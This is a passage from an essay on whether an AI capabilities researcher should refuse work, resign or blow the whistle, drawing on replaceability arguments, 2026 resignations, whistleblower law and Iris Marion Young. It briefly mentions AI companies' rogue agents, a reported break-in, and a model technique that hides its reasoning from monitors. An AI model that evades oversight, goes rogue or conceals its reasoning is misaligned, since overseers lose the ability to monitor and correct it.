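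If Sam comes from a safety team instead, the capabilities work loses only 0.145 and the safety work loses Sam, which might make Ruth's departure harmful overall. If he would otherwise have designed software for a bank, his absence from that job does little harm to anyone's safety. Ruth may be able to guess which is more likely, because she will know where her company usually recruits.

### Who remains when the worried leave

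The replacement may also care less about the danger. *Do you work at an AI lab?* is an online post that begs AI company staff to quit. One commenter put the chance that AI will kill everyone above 50% but still advised them to stay. The commenter expected their replacements to be almost as good at capabilities research and to care far less about the risk, and thought it would be better to have worried staff in place if many of them might one day press their bosses to pause.

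A participant in another online discussion argued that people influence the culture where they work, so if many worried employees had left earlier, AI companies would have disclosed less about their rogue agents and done more to hide the problem. The participant guessed that shaming researchers into leaving would slow AI by 1% and reduce the field's awareness of the risk by 10%.

If worried researchers left a company, its work could plausibly slow only slightly while the share of its researchers who are worried fell sharply. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers, 300 of them seriously worried, and half of the worried ones leave. The company fills 95% of the vacancies with recruits who each contribute 90% as much as the person they replace, and one in ten recruits is worried. The company would lose about 2% of its research capacity, while the share of worried researchers would fall from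 30% to about 17%.

The replies are also strong. Another participant said the comparison was wrong because a person who leaves can spend the same effort opposing the company from outside, and that whether staying or leaving works better depends on how "far gone" the company is. This participant thought Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had done more good by quitting than he could have by staying. If people came to see building AI as bad, talented candidates would also be less willing to apply, and both r and q′ would fall. In the thread under the original plea, its defenders answered that it was already time for a pause, and that staff who would not quit could strike or unionize.

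A worried researcher is useful only if her worry changes what the company does. If the company listens to her and launches the model anyway, v is close to zero, however many of her colleagues agree with her. Like q − r·q′, v should be measured as a difference, between what Ruth would achieve inside the company and what her replacement would achieve there. The argument for staying is therefore stronger for someone who helps decide when a model is safe enough to train further than for someone who privately disapproves and works on the next model.

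### Whether replaceability bears on wrongness at all

The argument so far has assumed that what matters is a researcher's effect on the outcome. But a hit man can't excuse himself by saying that his client would have hired somebody else. MacAskill accepts this, and excludes "reprehensible" careers from his argument, partly because the reasons against them that don't depend on consequences are much stronger. His paper is also about which careers altruists have most reason to choose, not what anyone is obliged to do.

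MacAskill does offer an explanation of why some harmful jobs are different. An oil company's carbon dioxide harms nearly everyone a little. If Sophie becomes an engineer there, she will cause no more emissions than her replacement would have, and she will give much of her salary to good causes, so some people will be better off and nobody will be worse off. MacAskill says that if the people at risk were well informed, they would all ask her to take the job. This is persuasive, since it is hard to see how Sophie wrongs people by doing what all of them would want. But on the numbers above, the argument doesn't support Ruth's staying. Because she is better at the work than her replacement would be, everyone on Earth is in slightly more danger if she stays, unless her influence inside the company makes up for it.

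Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) contains the classic argument against judging each act only by the difference it makes. Suppose two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Neither gunman makes a difference to whether he dies, yet it would be absurd to say that neither does wrong. Parfit argues that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone, even if it harms nobody by itself. The people who together cause the harm are the smallest group that would have prevented it by all acting differently.

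So if Ruth and her colleagues could have stopped the model by all refusing, she can't defend herself by saying that the others would have carried on without her. She may still be able to say that Sam would have replaced her, because both of Parfit's gunmen shoot, whereas Sam would work on the model only if Ruth left. If the company could replace the whole team, the team's refusal would not have prevented the model either. The smallest group that could have prevented it by refusing would then include people who have never worked there, and it would be odd to say that they are harming anyone now.

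Parfit also thought that replacements can matter. In another of his examples, four people can save a hundred trapped miners by standing on a platform that raises a lift. If I were one of the four, I might credit myself with saving twenty-five lives. But a fifth person is ready to take my place, and I could save ten other people elsewhere. Parfit says I should go and save the ten. The example concerns a positive duty, and it supports Ruth in considering what would happen without her when she asks where she can do most to reduce the risk. It doesn't show that a replacement would free her from a negative duty not to contribute. On the accounts of complicity discussed earlier, Kutz would say it wouldn't, while Lepora and Goodin would count her contribution as smaller.

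The philosopher Julia Nefsky offers another explanation of why an act can matter without making a difference. In *Featured Philosop-her* (2016), she describes a woman who votes for Hillary Clinton and thinks of her vote as real progress towards a Clinton victory. If someone points out that one vote almost certainly won't decide the election, the woman may fall back on other reasons, such as her duty as a citizen. Nefsky thinks the woman's original thought was right, because an act can help bring about an outcome without making a difference to it. *How You Can Help, Without Making a Difference* (2017) gives the full account, which covers acts that could be part of what causes an outcome. Such an act is not superfluous if, when the person acts, the outcome might still fail to happen at least partly because too few people act that way.

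We can apply Nefsky's account to harm as well. If the company might run short of people able to prepare its data, Ruth helps to build the model by doing the work, even if it turns out that the company had enough people without her. If a hundred equally good candidates are waiting, there is no risk of a shortage and her work looks superfluous. So Ruth still needs to know enough about her replacements to tell whether the company might run short, but that is easier to find out than whether her own departure would make a difference.

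Fanciullo's *What Is the Point of Helping?* disputes Nefsky's solution. One can accept that an act helps and still ask why that is a reason for or against doing it if the outcome would be the same regardless. Many consequentialists think the puzzle disappears once we count probabilities, because a contribution that seems to make no difference usually has a small chance of making a big one. Ruth's resignation, for example, might be the one that delays the launch. On this view, the strength of her reason to leave is proportional to the expected harm she would prevent, so we again have to calculate that harm.

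I think it matters morally whether someone else would do the work. If it didn't, Schindler should have left his factories to a more efficient manager. But being replaceable usually weakens Ruth's reason to stop without removing it.

### When AI systems do the research

The replacement for a researcher who refuses or leaves may be an AI model, since frontier companies now use their own models for much of the work their researchers used to do. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. In September, the company's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed a regular public index of such work. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports the main result, which is that Claude "led" 26%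 of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means that the model can do most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area the company measured.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of effort by AI agents for every workday of human labour. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this figure measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they can replace.

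Outsiders can't easily check any of this. *When AI Builds AI*, by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says that the evidence depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had better access when it spent about 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data. AP reports that METR estimated the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and believed that much of the speed-up came from AI. The estimate may not hold for messier work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make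 METR's work harder to check, but says that publishing the details might help others go faster.

OpenAI and Anthropic both say that people still do the work that requires judgement. At OpenAI, people set research priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a model. Over half of the successful agent tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Anthropic says humans are still better at choosing problems, deciding which results to trust and recognising dead ends.

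Automation therefore makes some people easier to replace than others. One OpenAI team has stopped holding sessions to help researchers fix their experiments, apparently because agents now do much of the troubleshooting. An infrastructure engineer who refuses that sort of task may hardly slow the company down. Ruth decides what goes into the training data, and the company probably still needs someone with her judgement, though her advantage may not last. Anthropic chose 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn and asked its models what to do next. Its best model in November 2025 made a better suggestion than the researcher 51% of the time, and by April 2026 the figure was 64%. Because the test used only moments like these, it doesn't show that the models have better judgement overall.

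Agents also increase how much each remaining researcher gets done, which can make a refusal matter more. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that agents multiply Ruth's contribution by four. They also help less able colleagues, so her replacement is now 95% as productive as she is, and the company has a 98% chance of finding one. By refusing, Ruth then prevents only 6.9% of the harm her work would do. But that work would now do four times as much harm, so she prevents nearly twice as much harm as before.

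A company can also redeploy computing power. When OpenAI put tighter security restrictions on its Astra model in August, the computing power used by Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in a week across the workloads OpenAI studied. Other models took up about 85% of the freed computing power. If Ruth's refusal delays a project, her company may likewise give the chips to another team. She can't assume that they will sit idle, though the change is still an improvement if the other team's project is less dangerous.

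If models also learn to choose which problems to work on, a company could immediately replace almost any researcher with little loss, and refusing would achieve little except as a public signal. A researcher who expects this within a few years has a reason to decide soon whether to refuse, while her company still needs her.

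## Refusing a task and leaving the job

If Ruth decides to stop, she can refuse the project or resign, silently or in public. Whether or not she leaves, she could also blow the whistle, which means giving specific information about wrongdoing or a hidden danger to someone who can act on it.

Which of these is enough depends on what she owes. She may have duties to stop contributing to the danger, to warn people about it and to help prevent it. Her duty to warn is a positive one, but it is stricter than a bystander's because she helped create the danger, just as a man who digs a hole in the road has more reason to put up a sign than a passer-by does.

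| | Stop contributing | Warn | Prevent the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declining an offer | Yes, from the start | Only if she says why | Only if the company cannot hire someone as good |
| Refusing a task | For that task | Her manager, at least | Only if the project slows or changes |
| Leaving silently | Yes, from her last day | No | Only if she is hard to replace |
| Resigning with public reasons | Yes, from her last day | Yes, if people hear and believe her | Only if those she warns act, or she is hard to replace |
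| Whistleblowing | No, unless she also refuses or leaves | Yes, whoever receives the information | Only if the recipient has the power to act and uses it |

Ruth needs nobody's cooperation to stop contributing. A warning needs an audience, and prevention usually needs a company or a government to behave differently.

### Ending one's own contribution

Lise Meitner, a physicist credited with the discovery of nuclear fission, declined an offer to join the Manhattan Project. She answered, "I will have nothing to do with a bomb!", according to Mental Floss' *I Will Have Nothing to Do with a Bomb!* The project went ahead without her.

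Refusing a single task withdraws less of a researcher's help than leaving the job does. If Ruth turns down the data work but takes over a colleague's evaluations, she may free the colleague to prepare the data. To stop contributing to the new model, she would have to move to work it doesn't depend on. But she gets a hearing that an outsider who declines a job offer may not get, because her manager has to find out why she refused and might change the plan.

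A researcher who leaves ends her contribution at once, unless she does the same work somewhere else. Jacob Coxon moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, partly because of Anthropic's reputation for safety, and continued doing pretraining research there. He resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and now thinks that neither company acts responsibly, so by his own later judgement his first departure only changed which company he was helping.

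Leaving also does nothing about work already done. If Ruth left, her company would go on using the filtering software she wrote. She can't be asked to undo that work, but having done it may give her a stronger duty to help repair the damage.

### Joseph Rotblat

The physicist Joseph Rotblat joined the Manhattan Project because he feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. In *Leaving the bomb project*, Rotblat (1985) recalls hearing General Leslie Groves say over dinner at Los Alamos in March 1944 that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, who were then allies. Towards the end of that year it became clear that the Germans had abandoned their own bomb, so Rotblat asked to leave, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. Holdren, in *Joseph Rotblat (1908-2005)*, calls him the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds.

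When Rotblat was leaving Los Alamos, its intelligence chief produced a thick dossier accusing him of planning to take the secrets of the bomb to the Soviets. Rotblat could show that much of it was invented, and the chief conceded that it was worthless but still forbade him to discuss his reasons for leaving. Security officials threatened to arrest him if he told his colleagues, according to The New York Review of Books. The official story was that he was worried about his wife, whom he had left in Poland.

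So Rotblat stopped contributing but could not warn anyone. The project continued, and the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan the following August.

An open resignation might have moved a few people. Rotblat recalls that some colleagues agreed the work should have stopped but feared for their careers, and people in that position are braver when they are not alone. Others were curious whether the calculations were right, or hoped the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Most, he says, had no moral scruples about the work and were content to let others decide how to use it. Making his reasons public probably would not have stopped a project staffed mainly by people like that.

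Rotblat's efforts to reduce the nuclear danger came after his resignation. He switched to medical physics so that he could decide how his research was used, helped to found the Atomic Scientists Association in Britain, and organised a travelling exhibition about nuclear energy called the Atom Train. His work with Bertrand Russell led to the Pugwash Conferences, with which he shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. These decades of effort fit the philosopher Iris Marion Young's view that withdrawing from an unjust structure does not discharge one's responsibility for it.

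Rotblat could have done all this without leaving the Manhattan Project early. At Pugwash he met former colleagues from the project who shared his concern, and they campaigned too, though his early departure probably gave him more authority. He didn't claim to be a better man than they were, and forty years later he said he could not guarantee that he would behave differently in a similar situation.

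### Resigning in public

AI researchers who leave can usually say why, and in 2026 many did. Their reasons are less alike than the headlines suggest.

Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, announced his resignation on 9 February in a letter saying that "the world is in peril". Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reports that he gave no specific reason for leaving, though he wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions. Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI the same week in a New York Times essay about her worries over advertising in ChatGPT. According to Scripps News' *AI safety shake-up*, she argued that users had told the chatbot about their medical fears and relationship troubles, and that selling advertising based on those disclosures would tempt the company to manipulate them. Her complaint is serious,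 but it does not depend on believing that AI poses a significant risk of extinction.

Alex Turner left Google DeepMind in July because Google had signed a deal with the Pentagon that, he says, set no binding limits on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. NDTV's *OpenAI Has Been Very Bad For The World* (2026) reports that before leaving, he had gained the support of more than 250 employees for a petition and sent the leadership a 25-page alternative. Google says it still opposes domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight.

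Coxon's resignation on 8 September is the closest to Ruth's case, since he did the same kind of work and left for fear of extinction. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that he accused both his employers of "gambling with our lives", but for different reasons. He said staff at OpenAI had not properly taken in what was at stake for civilisation. Staff at Anthropic, he said, understood the risks well but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as responsible.

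He told Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, that he had been at Anthropic for four months and left two months before any of his shares there would have vested. He still holds shares in OpenAI, so he keeps some financial interest in the race, but he can fairly say that he no longer gains by praising Anthropic. He also told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but he feared that the pressure to race would force it to do so later.

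Three colleagues who still worked at Anthropic backed Coxon publicly. Evan Hubinger wrote that Coxon was correct and that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Joe Benton called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". All three helped to warn the public without resigning, so the duty to warn doesn't by itself require anyone to leave. But speaking from inside a company is easier when a former colleague has just spoken out and a hundred million people are watching.

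More departures followed. Bilal Chughtai, who had worked on safety at Google DeepMind, wrote the next week that AI "has the potential to kill us all" (Asianet Newsable, *Now, A Google AI Researcher Quits*). By early October, David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, had quit. He argued in The Atlantic that AI companies should run like nuclear plants (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). He complained that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error" (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards*).

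By early December Vie McCoy had also left OpenAI. Amar Ujala's *ओपनएआई के शोधकर्ता ने दिया इस्तीफा*, a Hindi newspaper report, says that McCoy feared humans would be left permanently powerless under machine rule, rather than extinct, and had come to feel that the job was not helping to prevent this.

Apart from Coxon, most of these people were not doing capabilities work. The duty to stop contributing to the danger gives a pretraining researcher a reason to leave even if nobody notices. But when the head of safeguards research leaves, the company loses safety work, so that duty can hardly have required the departure unless the work mainly helped make a dangerous product look respectable. Sharma, Turner, Chughtai and Robinson therefore have to justify leaving mostly by the value of the warning, by what they do next, or by a particular objection like Turner's.

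### What followed and what it caused

Coxon did not expect to slow the race by himself. Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence* reports that he presented his exit as adding one more insider to the growing number speaking out. He also asked his former colleagues whether they wanted to start training a superintelligent system without a rigorous understanding of its mind.

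Coxon's announcement drew more than 125 million views, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares this with 6.1 million for Jan Leike's 2024 post about leaving OpenAI, which said much the same thing, and about a million for Sharma's post in its first 48 hours. Within two days of Coxon's post, Senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell", and a former British Treasury minister had called for a treaty on superintelligence.

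Other developments that followed Coxon's post were already under way. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced their plan to ban superintelligence on 3 September, five days before the post. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) lists two more bills that House members introduced in July. One would require audits of AI developers, and the other would require a means of shutting down their systems. A fourth proposal, the Stop Rogue AI Act, appeared the day after the post, but its sponsors cited the Hugging Face break-in.

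It is harder to tell whether Coxon's post influenced Dario Amodei's essay calling for slower development. Amodei published the essay on 12 September, and Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon agreed with him. Coxon's post may have led them to speak sooner. But METR's report on the Hugging Face break-in had come out shortly before, and Coxon told the Wall Street Journal that the report had shaken him too. If it also alarmed the executives, they might have spoken out without him.

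The clearest effect is the support from Hubinger, Marks and Benton, because they were responding to him. He surely also caused some of the surge in public attention, though *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) says the executives' statements added to it.

Lichtenberg suggests that Coxon's post spread when Leike's didn't because the public was ready to hear it. By September, 64% of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos poll opposed building data centres rapidly, and many were worried about their electricity bills. Lichtenberg also describes what Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a claim comes to seem more plausible because people keep repeating it. A cascade can spread a true claim as easily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience isn't evidence for or against his view.

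A resignation that draws wide attention because conditions were favorable still causes that attention, but the next person to resign can't assume the same conditions. The resignations of Coxon, Leike and Sharma averaged about 44 million views, with a median of 6.1 million, and these were famous enough for a journalist to compare. Ruth should expect far fewer views when she estimates the value of a public signal.

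Drawing attention to a danger also falls well short of preventing it. On 14 September President Trump called the claim that AI would destroy the world a "hoax". In November the Democrats won both houses of Congress, and an NBC exit poll found that more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. Even so, on 1 December *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) described the shape of the new Congress's AI policy as unclear. The poll result includes both voters who resent data centres and voters who fear extinction, and the two groups may want quite different laws.

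### The duty to warn and its limits

Ruth has a duty to warn people if they face a serious danger that they don't know about or don't believe in, and she can tell them something that would help them judge it. She can fulfil this duty even if nobody acts on what she says. People can't consent to a risk, or vote against it, until they have heard of it, so her warning helps them even if they then decide to carry on.

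So the duty weakens as other people fulfill it. After September 2026 the public hardly needed one more researcher to report that AI developers fear extinction. Another report would make the claim a little more credible, especially if it came from someone senior, but each adds less than the last. Ruth may still owe the public information that only she and a few colleagues have, for example that her company means to skip a safety test before it trains the next model. Coxon disclosed little of this kind. He mostly reported what people in the industry believe, and he said he had seen no wrongdoing of the kind he feared at Anthropic, although Mills's headline calls him a whistleblower.

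Specific information is usually confidential. Ruth promised to keep her employer's secrets, and the promise gives her a duty that a grave danger can override but a small worry can't. Often she won't need to break the promise. She can say publicly that she thinks the next model has a one in ten chance of leading to catastrophe, and why she distrusts the company's tests, without revealing how the model works.

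Some technical details are also dangerous to publish. On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called the report confused but worried that it could start a race to build models that nobody can monitor. Even someone who published such a technique as a warning might teach rivals to copy it. Ruth would do better to give the technical details to a regulator or an agreed outside assessor and tell the public only that the problem exists.

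Even careful researchers may get into trouble. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted in the Hindustan Times, reports that OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, in the autumn of 2026. The company suspected them of leaking details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher. Balesni says he had permission to talk to Greenblatt about a proposal for keeping models' reasoning readable, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it. OpenAI says it fired the three for breaking clear rules on sensitive information, not for raising safety concerns. All three deny sharing confidential information outside the company.

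An outsider can't tell who is right, but Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to raise concerns or talk to third parties. If so, the company will hear fewer warnings from its remaining staff.

### Legal protection for whistleblowers

Most whistleblower laws protect people who report breaches of the law. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that such laws didn't help them, because the risks they feared were not yet illegal. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) recall that one signatory, Daniel Kokotajlo, had risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage OpenAI. The company backed down after press coverage.

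California has since gone further. Section 1107.1 of its Labor Code, which Counsel Stack reprints, bars frontier developers from silencing or punishing "covered" employees who report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. An employee needs only reasonable cause to believe the danger exists. Counsel Stack's *California § 1107* (2026) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars in damage. Ruth's estimate of a one in ten chance of human extinction would easily qualify if she has good grounds for it.

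A capabilities researcher may not qualify for some of the whistleblower protections in SB 53, a Californian act passed in 2025. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that these cover employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A member of the safety team presumably fits that description, but a researcher who chooses training data may not. The act also protects any employee who reports a breach of it. All of these protections apply only to people whose employment contracts fall under Californian law.

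The section protects reports to the state's Attorney General, to a federal authority, and to people inside the company with authority over the employee or the power to investigate. It doesn't list journalists or the public, so it would not have covered Coxon's post. Developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports, tell the employee each month how the investigation is going, and report to their directors at least quarterly, as Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* explains.

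The United States has no federal whistleblower law written for AI staff. Sayidali and colleagues say it is unclear whether existing law would have protected a hypothetical OpenAI employee who foresaw the Hugging Face break-in and warned the government. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would close much of the gap by covering current and former employees and contractors who report a substantial danger, whether or not it is illegal. He introduced the bill in May 2025 and tried to speed it through the Senate in late September 2026, but it was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

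In the European Union, the AI Act applies the 2019 Whistleblower Directive to people who report breaches of the Act. The Directive also protects some disclosures to the public, for instance when there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest. But it covers only breaches of the law, so an employee whose company is dangerous but breaks no law is in much the same position as the 13 people who signed the letter in 2024.

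A law against retaliation also helps only employees who can prove it happened. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. The company said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues observe that almost nobody could prove the firing was retaliation. An employee who expects a dispute like this should take legal advice before she speaks and keep a dated record of what she reports and to whom, as far as her duty of confidentiality permits.

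## Iris Marion Young on why withdrawing is not enough

A researcher who resigns and says why has stopped contributing to the danger and has warned people about it, but the companies, investors and governments that keep the danger growing are still there. The political philosopher Iris Marion Young argued that people who take part in an unjust social process share a responsibility to change it, and that leaving the process does not fulfill that responsibility. Her examples were housing and clothing factories. She never wrote about AI companies, so applying her argument to Ruth takes some inference, and some parts of it fit better than others.

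### Sandy's search for a home

In *Political Responsibility and Structural Injustice*, Young (2003) describes Sandy, a single mother of two who works as a sales clerk in a suburban shopping mall. A developer has bought her run-down building in the city centre and plans to turn it into condominiums. Sandy already spends more than three hours a day on buses to and from work, so she looks for somewhere closer. Most homes near the mall are family houses, and she can't afford the few flats. An agent goes out of his way to help her. She applies for a housing subsidy but learns that the wait is about two years. The decent flats within her budget are so far from the mall that she needs a car, and she spends her savings on the down payment. After two months she settles for a one-bedroom flat 45 minutes' drive from work, where the children will have the bedroom and she will sleep in the living room.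 The landlord then asks for a deposit of three months' rent, as landlords there usually do. She no longer has the money and may become homeless.

Sandy has done nothing to deserve this. Nor is it bad luck, because anyone could predict that some people will lack a decent home in a city with a healthy market economy and little non-profit housing. But it is hard to find anybody who has wronged her. Her old landlord sold a building he was free to sell, and he had no legal or customary duty to find her another home. Well-paid professionals who want to live in the centre give investors a reason to pay for conversions, yet nobody can trace Sandy's eviction to one buyer's decision. Lenders, planners, brokers and tenants all follow the accepted rules, and many of them regret the result.

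Young calls this a structural injustice. In *Responsibility and Global Justice* (2005), she says that such an injustice exists when people's actions within institutions combine to put large groups under a systematic threat of domination or deprivation, while giving other people power or abundance. Past decisions about where to build roads and railways limit what anyone can do now. Even Sandy contributes a little. She wants to live in the suburbs partly because everyone thinks they are more comfortable, and when enough people act on that belief, shops and good schools leave the city and the suburbs do become more comfortable.

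The race between frontier companies works similarly. A careful company hurries because it expects careless rivals to hurry. Investors fund whichever company is ahead, chip makers sell to all the companies, and customers switch to the better model. Hardly anyone involved wants a catastrophe, and each can say that someone else leaves them little choice. Coxon described his colleagues at Anthropic in similar terms.

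Unlike most structural injustices, which benefit some people at the expense of others, extinction would kill the shareholders along with everyone else. Still, shareholders and staff get the money and influence now, and people who get neither run the same risk with no say in it. Another difference is that Sandy's hardship has already begun, while the catastrophe may never come. Young's definition requires only a systematic threat, but if the risk from AI were very small, it would be hard to call the race an injustice on these grounds.

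### Liability and social connection

When something bad happens, people usually look for whoever caused it and blame that person if she acted voluntarily and knew enough about what would follow. Young calls this the liability model, and she includes cases in which the law makes someone pay for damage without proof of fault. She thinks law and morality need it. But under this model nobody is to blame for the general housing shortage, so people tend to conclude that Sandy's situation is a misfortune they have to accept.

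She therefore adds a social connection model, in which people are responsible for an injustice because their actions contribute to the process that produces it. The full version of *Responsibility and Global Justice* (Young, 2006) lists five differences between the two models.

| | Liability model | Social connection model |
|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible | Those who caused the harm, which tends to clear everyone else | Everyone whose actions feed the process |
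| What has gone wrong | Someone departed from an acceptable normal | The normal arrangements are themselves unjust |
| Direction in time | Mainly the past | Mainly the future |
| How people share it | Each answers for a harm one can trace to her | Each bears a part that nobody can separate from the rest |
| How people discharge it | By accepting punishment or paying compensation | Only by acting with others to change the process |

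Young's main example is the sweatshop. J.C. Penney, an American department store, bought clothes through an importer, which passed its orders to an exporter in the Philippines. The exporter used a local contractor, who divided the work among small factories and people sewing at home. The store had more than 2,000 suppliers in over 80 countries. If a factory manager hires thugs to beat up workers who try to organise, the manager and the thugs are guilty of a crime. Young says finding them guilty does not absolve the multinational that sells the clothes or the customers who wear them. Closing the factory would not help much either, because two more would probably open somewhere else.

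The closest parallel in Young's article to a researcher who quietly resigns is a shopper who reads a leaflet about garment workers' conditions and stops buying the clothes. Young points out that one shopper's refusal won't change anyone's working conditions. The shopper would do better to persuade other people that the conditions are unacceptable and work with them to change the rules, often through the state.

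In her 2003 lecture, Young explains why a person who refuses to take part may still have more to do. Following Robert Goodin, she distinguishes a duty from a responsibility. A person fulfils a duty by performing or avoiding certain acts. A person with a responsibility must work towards an outcome and judge for herself how to do so. She can therefore obey every moral rule and still fail in her responsibilities, if she could have achieved more. If Ruth has a responsibility to make the race less dangerous, she still has it after she fulfils her duty to stop building the model.

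We shouldn't read this too strictly. Ruth can't end the race by herself, and it would be absurd to say she has failed in her responsibility merely because the race continues. Young can reasonably ask her only to do her fair share of a joint effort.

### Arendt and the Germans who withdrew

Young developed the contrast between withdrawing and acting politically further in *Responsibility for Justice*, which she left unfinished at her death and Oxford University Press published in 2011. One chapter discusses Hannah Arendt, the German-Jewish political theorist who fled the Nazis and later reported on the trial of Adolf Eichmann. Arendt wrote that guilt "always singles out" a person, whereas people can be responsible for things they have not done.

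Young reads Arendt as dividing Germans into four groups by their relation to the Nazis' crimes. Some were guilty because they committed the crimes or directly helped to. A much larger group committed no crime but passively supported those who did by carrying on with their jobs and social lives. A third group withdrew to keep their distance from the regime, and a few people opposed it in public. Young thinks that those who withdrew may deserve moral admiration but that only the public opponents took political responsibility. Marin (2024) explains in *Structural Responsibility* that, for Young, an act is political when it is public and aims to get other people to join in. By that definition, a man who resigns from the civil service and says nothing has not acted politically, because he has not tried to get anyone to join him.

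In *Two forms of responsibility*, Beck (2020) disputes much of Young's interpretation, but the passages he quotes support her view that, for Arendt, withdrawing kept a person innocent but did nothing for anyone else. In these passages, which come from two lectures that Young does not cite, Arendt says that only Germans who withdrew from public life altogether could avoid becoming implicated in crimes. She also says that such a retreat is irresponsible from the community's point of view, because "its standard is the self and not the world".

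But Arendt did not criticise these people for withdrawing. She thought political responsibility requires at least a little political power, that complete powerlessness is a valid excuse, and that no one could expect ordinary Germans to resist a totalitarian state. Ruth can't use this excuse. She can vote, publish, join a campaign and talk to legislators, and the worst she is likely to face is a lawsuit or the end of her career in the industry. An engineer whose visa depends on her employer has less freedom than Ruth, though far more than a German had under Hitler. So the case against silent withdrawal is stronger in a democracy than it was in Arendt's example.

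Beck mainly objects that Arendt did not separate guilt from responsibility as sharply as Young does. Arendt thought that many Germans were guilty of a kind of thoughtlessness, a refusal to ask themselves whether what they were doing was right. She also rejected the "cog theory", which excuses the replaceable parts of a system from personal responsibility for its crimes. Young herself objected that Arendt based political responsibility on membership of a nation and made it as backward-looking as guilt. *Debating Collective Responsibility* (2017) defends Arendt against this, arguing that her conception is political and therefore looks forward. This dispute matters little to Ruth, since Young's argument has to stand on its own premises.

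### The argument against stopping at withdrawal

We can set out that argument, adapted to AI, as follows.

1. The race to build frontier AI is a structural injustice.
2. Everyone whose actions help to sustain a structural injustice shares responsibility for changing it.
3. A person can discharge this responsibility only by joining others in public efforts to change the structure.
4. Someone who merely withdraws makes no such effort.
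5. So someone who merely withdraws has not discharged her responsibility.

Premise 2 makes people responsible because they contribute, so it may not apply to Ruth once she leaves and stops contributing. Young could reply that hardly anyone withdraws completely. Beck reads her as holding that even shoppers who avoid sweatshop clothes remain responsible, because they still belong to the networks that produce those clothes. Likewise, Ruth will still pay taxes to a government that promotes the industry, and she will probably use AI products at work. She may also own shares in her former employer. But nearly the same is true of most adults in rich countries, and it would be strange if five years of pretraining work left her with no more responsibility than a dentist who uses a chatbot.

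Her past work seems to make the difference. The company still uses her methods, she trained some of the people who now run the project, and her results helped convince investors that a larger model was worth paying for. The injustice she helped sustain continues partly because of her. This reason is more backward-looking than Young would like, but her model of responsibility does not exclude it. Young says assigning responsibility always has a backward-looking side, and that the two models differ only in how much they emphasize it.

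Even if Ruth cut every tie, she might still have a responsibility. Beck argues that strangers can have a responsibility to change a structure they have no connection to. He imagines an isolated country whose people need outside help against brutal repression. In his view, connection gives a person a weighty reason to act, but not the only possible one.

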